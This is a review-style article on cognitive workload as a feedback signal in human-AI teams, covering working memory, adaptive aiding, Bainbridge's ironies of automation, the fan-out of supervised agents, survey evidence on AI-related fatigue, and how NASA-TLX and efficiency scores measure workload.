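# Cognitive workload as a feedback signal in human-AI teams, and its effect on what teams learn

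## Workload, human-AI teams and team learning: the basic ideas

Mental workload is the share of a person's limited mental capacity that a task takes up at a given time. Psychologists and engineers have long studied it in pilots, drivers and control-room staff, largely to prevent mistakes. An AI system can reduce a person's workload by drafting, sorting, steering or deciding on their behalf, but it can also add to it by producing alarms, suggestions and errors that they have to read. Some designers therefore build systems that estimate the user's workload and give more help when it is high and less when it is low. But people become competent through effort, so a system that keeps its users comfortable may in time leave them unable to do the work themselves or to notice when the system does it badly.

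### What mental workload is

The definition above is one of many. Longo, Wickens and colleagues (2022), in *Human Mental Workload*, compiled 68 definitions from the literature and concluded that none is universally accepted. Many of the 68 share the idea that a person has finite mental resources and a task draws on them. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), in *Ergonomic principles related to mental workload* (2017), leaves "mental workload" open as an umbrella term and defines two narrower terms exactly. Mental stress is the total of outside influences that act on a person's mind, and mental strain is their immediate effect within that person. Workload in the sense of capacity in use is close to mental strain.

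Workload therefore differs from the amount of work. Given the same forty customer complaints, a clerk who has answered thousands spends far less thought on each than a new clerk does. Surroundings also affect workload. Longo and colleagues give the example of pupils in a noisy classroom, who probably carry a higher load than pupils taught the same lesson in a quiet one.

Stress in the everyday sense, a feeling of tension or threat, is different from workload (ISO's "stress" is deliberately neutral). A surgeon can work near full capacity and feel calm. Instruments have trouble telling stress and workload apart because the body reacts to both in similar ways. *Systematic review of neurophysiological assessment techniques and metrics for mental workload evaluation* lists pupil size, skin temperature and certain brain rhythms among the signals that shift under both stress and high workload, and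 emphasizes the need to distinguish the two. A sensor that cannot do so may trigger help with a task when the person is stressed by a hostile supervisor.

Workload leads to fatigue, which ISO defines as a temporary impairment that depends on how intense and how long the preceding strain was, and that goes away with rest. Dull, uniform work produces states that feel similar, such as monotony and reduced vigilance, but these generally lift when the activity changes. Fatigue also increases workload, because a tired person feels more strain from the same demands.

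### Working memory and the two ends of the range

Much of the limit on capacity comes from working memory, the small store in which a person holds and uses information while thinking. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* recounts the two best-known estimates of its size, Miller's figure of about seven items and Cowan's of about four chunks, where a chunk is a meaningful group. For example, the digits 911007101123 are twelve items if read one by one, but only four chunks to someone who recognizes an emergency number (911), James Bond (007), a beginners' course (101) and a count to three (123). The limit also depends on the material. People can recall around eight digits or close to six concrete words, but only one or two shaded cubes. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* describes experiments in which Chen and Cowan stopped participants from silently rehearsing. Participants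 then recalled about three chunks, however long the list was.

Researchers still disagree about the nature of the limit on working memory. *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity* describes two views, one that memory has a fixed number of slots and the other that it is a shared resource spread more thinly with each added item. For workload, this dispute matters less than chunking, the grouping of several items into one. An experienced control room operator may see one failing pump in six dials that look unrelated to a novice. Because practice changes what counts as a single item, the same task comes to take up less of a person's working memory.

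Overload is workload high enough to harm performance or readiness, and underload is workload low enough to harm either. *Supervised Classification of Operator Functional State Based on Physiological Data*, a study of people piloting drone swarms, describes a state between comfort and overload in which the operator maintains performance, but only through mental effort close to their limit. The operator cannot sustain this effort and becomes fatigued. Because performance can stay good this close to the limit, it is poor evidence that an operator has capacity left.

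Underload is less intuitive, but it is easy to see in control rooms. For *German version of subjective methods for measuring activation, mental workload, and attention*, Rey-Becerra, Tegtmeier and colleagues (2026) interviewed six dispatchers at a German energy supplier. In quiet periods the dispatchers watched passively, grew bored and lost attention. Then a network failure would bring several tasks and a lot of information at once, and the dispatchers described the sudden switch from calm to pressure as especially exhausting. Six interviews are a small sample, but they suggest that a single shift can include both underload and overload, in which case an average over the shift would make the workload look moderate.

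Writers often draw the relation between workload and performance as an inverted U, with performance best at moderate load and poor at either extreme. *Cognitive state monitoring for neuroadaptive information visualization* (2026) still presents the curve as an established finding. The usual authority for it is the Yerkes-Dodson law, which is weak support because it comes from an experiment more than a century old. Hancock and Ganey (2003), in *From the Inverted-U to the Extended-U*, point out that the original report dealt with animals learning under compulsion and bears only tangentially on people under stress. They would replace the curve with an "extended U", which explains performance by attention and the ability to adapt rather than by a single scale of arousal. Corbett (2015), in *From law to folklore*, goes further and finds that the law has no basis in empirical fact.

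Corbett criticizes the management practice of keeping employees under stress so that they perform better. This criticism does not refute the more modest observation that people perform badly when overloaded and lose focus when idle. In the research that Longo and colleagues survey, the best level of arousal is higher for simple and familiar tasks than for complex and unfamiliar ones, and skilled people perform best at a higher level of task complexity than unskilled people do. The inverted U is therefore a rough summary of many different curves, and there is no single peak that a designer could look up and aim for.

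### Human-AI teams and what they can learn

A human-AI team consists of one or more people and one or more AI systems whose tasks depend on each other and serve a common goal. The person who works with, supervises or checks the AI is the operator. *Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way* (Berretta, Tausch and colleagues, 2023) compares several definitions, some of which require much more than a common goal, such as an AI that conveys its intentions. Researchers also use the term for very different teams. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, sorted 53 experimental papers into five types of team. In one study, a person and a face-recognition system decided whom to admit to a restricted building. In another, two people and an AI flew a photographic reconnaissance mission. Hughes and Habli doubt that findings about one type apply to another, and that doubt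 extends to findings about workload.

Members of a team depend on one another, which distinguishes a team from a person with a tool. The degree of dependence varies. In the loosest arrangement, each member contributes separately to the result. In a tighter one, one member must finish before another can begin, as when an editor checks an AI's draft before it goes out. Dependence is tighter still when members go back and forth, as a programmer and a coding assistant do, and tightest when all members work on everything jointly. The relevant question for workload is how much the AI's actions change what the person has to attend to. Whether to call the AI a "teammate" is partly a matter of taste.

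Team learning means gains that last beyond a single session, and a human-AI team can make them in three areas. The most obvious is the members' own skill at the job. Lou, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Unraveling Human–AI Teaming*, use the term task-work, from older research on human teams, for what each member does to carry out a particular function.

People can also learn when to trust the AI, but they may learn this badly from experience alone. Abbass, Petraki and colleagues (2015), in *Trusted Autonomy and Cognitive Cyber Symbiosis*, summarise experiments by Dzindolet and colleagues on automated decision aids. Newcomers tended to assume that the aid was trustworthy and relied on it even where their own judgement was better. After some time with the aid, they neglected it even where it outperformed them. The neglect disappeared when they received continuous feedback comparing the aid's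 performance with their own, which experience alone had not given them.

The remaining area is coordination, which covers who does what, when to hand over, and what the other member needs to know. According to Berretta and colleagues, research on human teams emphasizes a shared mental model, meaning that members have a matching understanding of the task and of each other's part in it. Gains in one area can hide losses in another. For example, a pair may coordinate smoothly because the human has learned to accept whatever the AI proposes, in which case output rises while the human's skill declines.

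### The fast loop and the slow loop

A feedback variable is a quantity that a system measures and uses to correct its behaviour. Some exercise bikes, for example, measure the rider's heart rate and use it as a feedback variable. The rider chooses a target heart rate, and the bike lowers the resistance when their pulse gets too high.

An AI can use a person's workload as a feedback signal. Suppose five alarms reach a dispatcher's desk at once. The alarms are the task demand, and the workload is the share of the dispatcher's capacity they take up, which is larger for a trainee than for a veteran. An instrument estimates the workload from the dispatcher's self-reports, performance or bodily signals, or simply from the number of alarms still waiting. When the estimate crosses a set level, called the trigger, the AI changes its behaviour. It might group the alarms by cause, draft a plan of action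 or hold back its less urgent messages. This changes the dispatcher's task and workload, and the cycle repeats. Each step can go wrong. For example, the estimate may be inaccurate, and a draft plan gives the dispatcher one more thing to check.

This is the fast loop, which runs in seconds to minutes. The dispatcher's skill hardly changes in that time, so help that works just reduces their workload.

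In the slow loop, skill changes over weeks to months. A dispatcher who regularly diagnoses faults gets better at it, so the same fault takes up less capacity and the dispatcher needs less help. If the AI makes the diagnoses instead, the dispatcher practises less and the skill fades. The same fault later imposes a heavier load, which sets off the trigger sooner, bringing more help and even less practice. So while the fast loop pulls workload back towards its target, the slow loop can push skill further in whichever direction it is already changing. ISO similarly distinguishes the effects of short exposure to strain from those of long or repeated exposure. It lists competence development among the long-term effects and treats it as a consequence of the strain that comes with active engagement in a task. But not all strain leads to learning. Effort spent decoding a bad display is mostly wasted,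 and cognitive load theory is the best-known attempt to separate such effort from useful effort.

The exercise bike also has a slow loop. As a rider gets fitter through training, the same resistance produces a lower pulse. A bike that lowered the resistance at every sign of effort would keep the pulse on target, but the rider would get no fitter, and the pulse reading would not show this. Similarly, a low workload reading may come from an expert who finds the job easy or from a novice for whom the AI is doing most of the work.

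### Fixed automation, adaptive aiding and Bainbridge's ironies

Both loops were already being discussed in the early years of computer control. The older approach was fixed automation, in which designers decided permanently which tasks the machine would do. They often used the "Fitts list", which assigned people and machines the tasks each did best. By the early 1980s several engineers thought this inadequate, partly because the best division of labour seemed to depend on how busy the person was. Bainbridge (1983) reviews their evidence in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on industrial plants and flight decks. Ephrath and Young had found that people controlled a single process better by hand, but that control in a complex cockpit simulator was better with an autopilot.

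The proposed answer was adaptive aiding, in which the computer steps in when the load is high. In an early version that Chu and Rouse built in 1979, the computer took over decisions once one other task was waiting if the operator was steering by hand, or once three were waiting if an autopilot was steering. The number of waiting tasks thus served as a proxy for workload. Rouse remarked that anything more refined would require computing workload in real time, which was then a serious obstacle. Operators' behavior was another obstacle. Bainbridge quotes a 1972 observation by Sinaiko that operators let the computer do most of the assignment work when loads were light and overrode it much more often when loads were heavy, which is roughly the opposite of what adaptive aiding assumes.

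Bainbridge's own argument concerns the slow loop. It holds that automation, by removing the easy parts of the work, can "make the difficult parts of the human operator's task more difficult". Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the operator with an arbitrary collection of remaining tasks. The operator must also watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. Taking over requires manual skill, which deteriorates without use; knowledge of the process, which develops only through use and feedback; and a current picture of what the plant is doing, which takes time to build. Operators who ran plants by hand would come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process, but someone who has to rescue an automated plant may have to act at once. A failure usually calls for unusual actions as well, so the operator needs more skill than average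 to take over, despite having had less practice.

Bainbridge's paper argues from other people's studies and does not itself measure the loss of skill. For manual control, it cites research comparing experienced operators, who brought a process smoothly to its new level, with inexperienced ones, who made it swing around the target. This comparison shows the value of skill but not how fast an expert loses it, and the paper gives no rate. The paper also raises a concern that would take years to test: the first automated plants ran well because their supervisors had once been manual operators, and later generations could not be expected to have the same skills.

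Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift or, failing that, giving them practice on a simulator. Such measures are still needed with adaptive aiding, because a computer that intervenes whenever workload is high takes away the hard parts of the job, rather than the easy parts that fixed automation takes away. Operators then lose practice in the situations that are rarest and matter most.

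## How AI assistance lowers and raises the operator's workload

Adaptive aiding makes sense only if the machine's help lowers the operator's workload, which it often does. But an AI that takes over a task also creates work, because the operator has to instruct it, wait for it, check the result and repair any mistakes. An operator with several AI systems must also switch between them and keep their work consistent. This added work can exceed the work the AI removes, leaving the operator with a higher workload than before.

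Workload depends on when work arrives as well as how much of it there is. Suppose an AI writes a dispatcher's log on a quiet evening, which saves half an hour when the dispatcher already has capacity to spare. During a network failure, the dispatcher then has to spend ten minutes confirming the AI's diagnosis. The AI has reduced the dispatcher's total work by twenty minutes, but it has added work at a time when the dispatcher has no spare capacity.

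### Who gets the relief

Yadav, Jörg and Jain (2026), in *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper*, describe a case in which assistance clearly lowered the operator's overall workload. They had 24 people in virtual-reality headsets control a robot "sheepdog" that herded a swarm of 25 simulated animals into a pen. With one interface, participants steered the dog continuously with a joystick. With the other, they pressed a button to choose a manoeuvre, such as circling to the left, and the software worked out the dog's path from the outline of the flock. After each 90-second trial, they filled in NASA-TLX, a questionnaire that scores perceived workload from six ratings. Mean workload was 9.66 with the buttons and 11.87 with the joystick, on a 21-point scale. Participants also penned about 20 animals with the buttons and about 10 with the joystick.

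The software took over planning the dog's path, and one participant said that steering by joystick had left no chance of a break. Participants had to learn four buttons and decide when to press them, but they had nothing extra to check because they were already watching the flock. The lack of extra checking probably explains much of the benefit, which may not carry over to an assistant that produces pages of text for someone to read. The trials were also very short. Ten of the 24 participants still preferred the joystick, one of them because it gave control over the dog at all times.

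Assistance can lower one team member's workload without lowering another's. *Workload Distribution Across Varying Assistance Levels in Simulated Mission Drives* (Stevenson, 2025) reports an experiment with 240 people in 40 teams of six. Each team drove a simulated convoy of three vehicles, with a driver and a lookout in each. Everyone searched the surroundings for target objects, and the lookouts also watched a series of shapes on a tablet and reported matches. Each team made four 16-minute drives: one without assistance, one in which the vehicles drove themselves, one in which a detection system alerted the lookout in the lead car to targets, and one with both kinds of assistance. The table shows mean workload on an updated NASA-TLX that runs from 0 to 100, averaged over its six ratings.

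| Drive | Drivers | Lookouts |
|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 41 | 48 |
| Detection alerts | 40 | 49 |
| Self-driving vehicles | 31 | 48 |
| Both | 33 | 49 |

Self-driving lowered the drivers' workload by about ten points but did not lower the lookouts', since they had never been steering. The detection alerts did not lower the lookouts' average workload either, which is more surprising because searching for targets was part of their job. But the lookout who received the alerts still had to see each target in person and confirm it on two tablets, and the shape task continued throughout. Only one lookout in three received alerts, so the average could also hide a modest benefit to that person. Because the lookouts' ratings hardly changed, they show only that automation gave lookouts little relief, and they do not support Stevenson's argument that it shifts the burden onto them.

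*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* summarises a meta-analysis of the "degree of automation", which is higher when a system recommends and carries out decisions than when it only gathers and analyses information. As the degree rose, workload tended to fall and routine performance improved, but operators understood the situation less well and performed worse when the automation failed and they had to take over. The workload result is fairly weak. Of the twelve experiments in which operators rated their workload, six found lower ratings with more automation, four found no difference and two found higher ratings. The higher ratings suggest that automation can add work as well as remove it.

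### The work that an AI adds

Instructing an AI takes time and thought that the operator could have put into the task itself. Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, surveyed 5,512 Korean workers in mid-2025. Most users of generative AI reported saving time or breaking even, but a small group reported that their work took longer. Suh and Oh think the likely causes are the effort of learning the tool and writing prompts, and trouble fitting the tool into existing routines. Of the 156 tasks they analysed, 140 took less time with AI and ten, including handling customer complaints, took more.

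People often cannot make use of the time they spend waiting for an AI agent. In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026), 16 people worked with an agent and then rated the experience on scales from 1 to 7. The median rating was 2 for whether they had made more progress on the task while the agent was working, and 6 for whether their attention had drifted away. With SIDECAR, a tool designed for these short waits, the medians were 5 and 3. Drifting attention probably also adds work once the agent finishes, because the person then has to recall what they asked for and why.

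Checking is the easiest part of the added work for operators to cut. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) decided how closely to check an AI's work based on the stakes, the time available, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. Under time pressure, they cared more about finishing than about understanding how the AI had produced its output. One participant said that as long as the goal is achieved, "you do not care what commands or outputs the AI is giving". A low reported workload can therefore mean either that the assistant is excellent or that the operator has stopped checking a poor one.

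Designers sometimes try to make checking easier by having the AI explain its actions, but the operator then has to read the explanations. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a review of experiments on such explanations, describes one in which more information about the system raised NASA-TLX workload scores, an increase the researchers attributed to the extra text. Other experiments found no change in workload, or a reduction, so explanations can save more effort than they take to read.

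When a check reveals a fault, the operator has to repair work they did not do. Programmers usually remember what they were trying to do in their own code, but they must work out how an assistant's code is supposed to function before they can fix it. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) describes a similar burden for people who monitor automated systems, who need time to reconstruct the system's state before they can intervene.

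An operator with several agents also has to switch between them and coordinate their work. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) gives the example of two coding agents that stop at the same time with questions for the same person. One is building a daily sales report and needs to know which time zone defines a business day. The agent could look for the answer itself, perhaps in the project's files. This takes time and may fail, but if it succeeds, the person isn't interrupted and has more attention for the other agent. The best choice for one agent therefore depends on how busy the person is and on what the other agents need. Coordination can become a separate job. The paper mentions an internal study at Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, in which employees developed tools to sort the competing requests from their agents.

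Fewer studies look at AI's total effect on workload. In *Developers' Experience with Generative AI* (2025), 22 software developers documented 445 tasks from their work, 120 of which involved AI. They rated their cognitive load significantly higher on the tasks with AI. AI may have added more work than it removed, but the developers chose when to use it and may have chosen it for their hardest tasks. The swarm experiment avoided this problem because every participant did the same task with both interfaces.

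### How many agents one person can supervise

For an operator who supervises several agents, a formula from robotics gives a rough limit. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* explains its two ingredients. Neglect time is how long the operator can ignore a robot before its performance drops below a set level. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to bring its performance back up. The maximum number of robots, called the fan-out, is then:

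maximum number = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Suppose a coding agent can work usefully for 16 minutes without attention, and the operator needs 4 minutes to check its work and give it new instructions. While the first agent works alone, the operator has time for 16 / 4 = 4 others before the first needs attention again, so the operator can manage at most five agents. If more careful checking doubles the interaction time to 8 minutes, the operator has time for only 16 / 8 = 2 others, and the maximum falls to three.

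Olsen and Goodrich's *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* introduces a related measure, robot attention demand, which is the fraction of the user's attention that goes into instructing one robot. An agent that needs 4 minutes out of every 20 takes up a fifth of the operator's time, so five such agents take up all of it. The fan-out is therefore the number of agents that leaves the operator no spare time, and a sensible number is somewhat lower. With three such agents, the operator is busy for 12 minutes out of every 20 and has 8 left in case one goes wrong.

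More capable agents may raise the limit less than expected. An agent that can work alone for 32 minutes instead of 16 will probably produce more to check. If checking time also doubles, from 4 minutes to 8, the maximum is still 32 / 8 + 1 = 5. An operator can raise the number more easily by skimming the output. Halving the interaction time this way allows more agents according to the formula, but the operator's performance may drop before anyone notices.

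The formula also gives only an upper bound for identical robots that work independently, and it is exact only if they need attention one after another. Real agents finish at irregular times, so two may need help while the operator is busy with a third. Switching between agents also takes time. If the operator needs an extra minute to recall what each agent was doing, interaction time rises from 4 to 5 minutes and the maximum number of agents falls from five to four.

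Neglect time is hard to determine. Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* bases its equation on activity time instead, which is how long a robot can act effectively before it needs a new command. The two times can differ greatly. For example, a coding agent may be able to work for an hour, but an operator who worries that it might delete important files will check on it every ten minutes. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that is more accurate than the common ones based on neglect time.

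### The "brain fry" survey

The best-known evidence that supervising AI is tiring comes from a survey of 1,488 full-time US workers by researchers at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) and the University of California, Riverside. Their article, *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, 2026), defines "AI brain fry" as mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools beyond one's cognitive capacity. According to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026), 14% of the workers who used AI said they had experienced it. Some described mental fog, headaches and slower decisions.

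Oversight was the most tiring way of using AI. According to ITPro's report on the article, workers whose jobs required a lot of AI oversight rated their mental effort 14% higher than those whose jobs required little. Their ratings of mental fatigue were 12% higher, and their ratings of information overload 19% higher. The number of tools also seemed to matter. In *'AI brain fry' is real*, Rogelberg (2026) writes that workers with up to three AI tools reported higher productivity, but that reported productivity dropped sharply among those with four or more. This is roughly what one would expect if each tool needs a share of the user's attention, although the workers were estimating their own productivity, not measuring output.

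The survey relies on self-reports and compares different people at one time, so it cannot show that oversight caused the fatigue. Jobs that involve a lot of AI oversight may be more demanding in other ways, and exhausted people may judge the same amount of oversight to be heavier. The question about brain fry, which Axios quotes, asks whether people have ever been mentally worn out by using or supervising AI too much, so respondents had to decide for themselves whether AI was the reason they were tired. BCG's own summary says only that AI tools "may be causing" mental exhaustion.

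Bedard and colleagues also report that, in the survey, using AI to replace routine or repetitive tasks was associated with less burnout. The CHRO Association notes, however, that it was not associated with less mental fatigue. Burnout is a chronic state that includes emotional exhaustion and negative feelings about work, whereas mental fatigue comes from using attention and working memory too heavily. Routine tasks may be dreary without requiring much attention or working memory, so handing them to an AI could make a job more pleasant but leave its most demanding parts untouched.

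### What happens to the time saved

Even when an AI removes more work than it adds, the operator may end up just as busy, because new tasks fill the time. Xingqi Maggie Ye and Aruna Ranganathan of the University of California, Berkeley, studied this at a US technology company with 200 employees. Ye observed work there over eight months and conducted more than 40 interviews. She told Counts, a writer at Berkeley's business school, that employees took on tasks that someone else would previously have done or that nobody would have attempted. She said they also sent prompts during lunch, before meetings and in the evening, so the pauses in their day began to disappear. They kept several tasks going at once, with AI running in the background while they reviewed code or sat in meetings.

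Employees often expanded their work without being asked. According to Fortune (2026), this was partly because AI made it easy to begin. Once employees regularly produce more, the extra output can become the expected standard, and they need to expand their work again to exceed it. Ye also noticed that people described a sense of momentum while working with the AI, but felt busier and more stretched when they looked back on their work as a whole. A workload questionnaire filled in straight after each task could miss this later feeling.

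The study covers a single company, and Suh and Oh found something different in their national sample. Koreans who had used generative AI in the past week reported that it cut their working time by 3.8% on average, though about half saved little or no time. The correlation between time saved and change in output was almost zero (0.008). Suh and Oh conclude that workers mainly took the savings as leisure on the job, but this depends on the workers' own estimates of time and output. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) mentions other evidence against the idea that saved time automatically fills with more work. In a large field experiment, AI saved knowledge workers time without a detectable change in their mix of tasks.

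These findings are compatible if the outcome depends on who controls the saved time. If a report now takes an office worker ten minutes instead of thirty and the manager does not know, the worker can keep the other twenty. This is harder at a company where colleagues are visibly using AI to do more. Even if the worker keeps the time, workload per hour can rise. If the AI takes the easy tasks, difficult decisions and checking fill a higher proportion of the shorter working week.

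### Why monitoring is tiring even when little happens

As an AI takes over more of a job, the operator may have little left to do except watch, which creates a risk of underload. *Operators' Load Monitoring and Management*, a study of aviation, predicts boredom, monotony and increased stress as pilots move from active control to passive monitoring. The predicted increase in stress suggests that having less to do is not necessarily restful.

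*Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) combined 41 studies with a total of 1,482 participants. The studies compared manual driving with partial automation, in which the car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises. On average, mental workload did not differ significantly between the two, but individual studies had conflicting results. In one, drivers rated their workload higher with the automation on, which the researchers attributed to the demands of supervising it for a long time. In another, drivers rated their workload lower, but those without experience of the automation reported no difference.

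The convoy experiment shows a similar pattern. When the vehicles drove themselves, the drivers' ratings of physical demand fell by about half, from 28 to 15, but their ratings of mental demand fell only from 52 to 46. They no longer had to steer, but they still had to search for targets and be ready to take back control. The lookouts, who mostly watched, rated their effort at about 60 in every drive, compared with 50 for drivers without any assistance. However, the lookouts had to watch two things at once, so they were not purely underloaded.

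A likely explanation is that monitoring requires attention but does little to hold it. Steering keeps drivers' minds on the road through constant small corrections, while supervising requires them to concentrate deliberately, without relaxing, because they may have to take over at any moment. Many drivers do not keep this up. Vasta and Biondi found that drivers were more likely to look away from the road and do other things, such as use a phone, when partial automation was on. These drivers fill their spare capacity much as the employees at the technology company filled their spare time, which relieves the boredom but leaves them less ready to take over.

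The effects of monitoring can take time to appear. Vasta and Biondi describe a study in which 71 people drove on real roads for 160 minutes and responded to a test signal every few seconds. Their reaction times were similar overall with and without automation, but their reactions slowed more quickly over the drive when the automation was on. In a simulator study, drivers with automation began to react more slowly than manual drivers after 40 minutes.

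This slowing is hard to interpret. Researchers usually take slower reactions as a sign of higher workload, because the main task leaves less capacity for responding to the signal. But in another study of partial automation, researchers took worse performance on the same kind of test as a sign of lower workload. A driver may react slowly because supervising the car takes up all their attention, or because they have stopped paying attention. If an adaptive system responded to slow reactions by taking over more of the driving, it might help an overloaded driver, but it would give an inattentive one even less to do.

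## Measuring workload with questionnaires and performance

One way to tell an overloaded driver from an inattentive one is to ask how hard the driver is working. Questionnaires are the most common measure of workload because they are easy to administer and need no special equipment. The standard one is NASA-TLX (Task Load Index), which NASA developed in the 1980s using more than 40 experiments in laboratories, simulators and aircraft. *Synthetic TLX* (Kuo, Morris and colleagues, 2026) reports that NASA-TLX appeared in nearly 10% of the papers at the 2024 meeting of CHI, a major conference on human-computer interaction.

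### Scoring NASA-TLX

The operator first rates the task on six scales, each a line divided into 20 equal steps and scored from 0 to 100. Mental demand, physical demand and time pressure describe what the task requires of the operator, while effort, frustration and performance describe how the operator copes with it. The performance scale runs from good to poor, so a high number means the operator thinks they did badly.

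The operator then weights the six scales by comparing them in pairs. For each of the 15 pairs, the operator picks the scale that contributed more to the workload of this task. A scale's weight is the number of times the operator picked it, from 0 to 5, so the weights add up to 15. The overall score is the sum of each rating times its scale's weight, divided by 15.

Suppose a dispatcher has just dealt with a network failure and gives these answers:

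| Scale | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Time pressure | 70 | 4 | 280 |
| Effort | 60 | 3 | 180 |
| Frustration | 50 | 2 | 100 |
| Performance | 40 | 1 | 40 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 310 | 15 | 1,000 |

The weighted score is 1,000 / 15 = 66.7. The plain average of the ratings, known as the raw TLX, is 310 / 6 = 51.7. More than half of the gap comes from physical demand, whose rating of 10 has a weight of one sixth in the plain average and zero in the weighted score.

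NASA introduced the weights because people mean different things by "workload" and because tasks load people in different ways. Weighting makes the score more sensitive to changes in whatever the operator considers the main source of load. If a better display cut the dispatcher's mental demand by 20 points, the weighted score would fall by 6.7 points, compared with 2.7 if it cut frustration by the same amount. The plain average would fall by 3.3 in either case.

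Many researchers nevertheless use the plain average, mainly because it saves time and the benefit of weighting is unclear. In *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, a survey of 550 studies, Hart (2006), one of the questionnaire's creators, found 29 that compared the two versions. The plain average was more sensitive in some, less sensitive in others and equally sensitive in the rest, "so it seems you can take your pick". *Investigating the Task Load* (2025) adds that the two scores correlate highly in some studies. A high correlation is expected if the six ratings tend to rise and fall together, as Hart says they often do, because the weights then make little difference. *Weight watchers* (Virtanen, Mansikka and colleagues, 2022) points out that the pairwise method also gives operators no direct way to declare two scales equally important.

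The version matters when comparing studies, because the same answers can produce a score of 52 in one version and 67 in another. Some researchers add the six ratings instead of averaging them, which would give this dispatcher 310 out of 600.

### What ratings after the task miss

Operators usually fill in the questionnaire once, after the task. A dispatcher who had three quiet hours and twenty frantic minutes must rate both with one set of ratings. Memory may be a smaller problem than it seems. In two simulations, one of helicopter flight and one of supervisory control, NASA found that ratings given later correlated highly with ratings given during the task. But the people rating later had a visual replay of what they had done, which an experimenter can stop after each segment to collect ratings. Without a replay or separate ratings for each segment, the questionnaire can't show when workload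 peaked.

A rating at the end of the shift also comes too late for the fast loop. The AI could ask for ratings during the shift, but asking would interrupt the dispatcher, and would do the most harm during the network failure, when the rating matters most.

Ratings are also relative. Hart warns that a rating can depend on what the person did just before, so a moderate task may seem easy after a hard one. Some people also fit their ratings to the range of tasks in the experiment, so that 80 means "among the hardest things I did today". For these reasons, Hart thought researchers were still a long way from a useful "redline", a score above which workload is too high. A designer who wants a trigger score, such as 70, cannot take it from the literature and would have to find one that suits the particular operators and job.

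A high score also does not necessarily mean that the operator had too much to do. Hart notes that people can rate the workload of an apparently undemanding monitoring task as extremely high because it is boring. The overall score combines effort that builds skill with effort wasted on a poor display, although the difference matters for learning.

### Performance and spare capacity

Performance measures avoid some of these problems. Researchers can record an operator's speed and accuracy on the main task without asking any questions. But good performance can hide that an operator is working close to their limit, as with the drone pilots.

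Suppose a dispatcher can handle at most 20 alarms an hour. Ten alarms take up half of this capacity, 15 take up three quarters, and 19 take up nearly all of it. The dispatcher may answer every alarm correctly in all three cases, so performance stays level while workload almost doubles. At 22 alarms, the dispatcher makes mistakes or falls behind. An adaptive system triggered by mistakes would have given no help at 19 alarms, when help could still have prevented those mistakes.

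In practice, the dispatcher would probably also start cutting corners before reaching the limit, for example by postponing the log or not double-checking the AI's diagnoses. If the researchers measure only how many alarms the dispatcher resolves, performance will still look steady. The problems appear later, when someone needs the log or a diagnosis turns out to be wrong.

A secondary task, like responding to the test signals in the driving studies, is meant to measure the capacity left over from the main task. A dispatcher might press a button whenever a tone sounds, taking 0.4 seconds in a quiet period and 0.9 seconds during a network failure. The slower response indicates less spare capacity only if the dispatcher puts the main task first. A dispatcher who concentrates on the tones will respond quickly even when overloaded, but will do worse at the main task.

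The side task also adds work, which inflates the workload it is supposed to measure. This is tolerable in an experiment, but few control rooms would want to distract staff with tones in an emergency. A less intrusive side task may not solve the problem. People seem to handle sights and sounds partly through separate channels, so a tone may disturb someone watching a screen less than a flashing light would, but it may also be a weaker measure of how busy the screen is keeping them.

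Combining measures helps to interpret slow responses. A driver who responds slowly is more likely to be overloaded if they also report a high workload. Even this combination can mislead, because a bored driver may also report a high workload. Signals from the brain, eyes and heart provide further evidence without interrupting the driver, though they have their own difficulties.

### The efficiency score

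Some researchers combine workload and performance into a single number. Paas and van Merriënboer (1993), in *The Efficiency of Instructional Conditions*, devised the method to compare ways of teaching. Workload and performance come in different units, so both are first standardised, meaning that each value becomes a distance from the average, measured in standard deviations (a standard deviation is the typical spread of the values). The score is then:

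efficiency = (standardised performance − standardised workload) / √2

An operator whose performance is 1.5 standard deviations above average and whose workload is 0.5 above average has an efficiency score of (1.5 − 0.5) / √2 = 0.71. A positive score means that performance is high relative to workload. On a graph of performance against workload, efficiency is zero along the diagonal where the two are equal, and dividing by √2 makes the score equal to a point's distance from that diagonal. The division shrinks every score by the same proportion, so it doesn't affect which of two conditions looks more efficient.

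The score is zero both for someone who performs well under a high workload (both one standard deviation above average) and for someone who performs poorly under a low workload (both one below). The formula also gives one standard deviation of performance the same weight as one of workload, which would be hard to justify for an air traffic controller. And because zero is the average of the people in the study, scores from different studies are not comparable.

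*Application of Cognitive Load Theory to Developing a Measure of Team Decision Efficiency* (Johnston, Fiore and colleagues, 2002) adapted the formula to teams by combining each member's workload with the whole team's performance. In the study, 96 US Navy officers in 16 teams defended a simulated ship against aircraft. Half the teams received extra training, and the two most senior members of each of these teams also had a decision-support display. These senior members had a mean efficiency of 0.20, compared with −0.32 for their counterparts in the other teams. Among the remaining officers, who did not have the display, the means were −0.05 with the training and 0.08 without it. This suggests that the display helped the people who used it, although the researchers could not assign officers to the two conditions at random.

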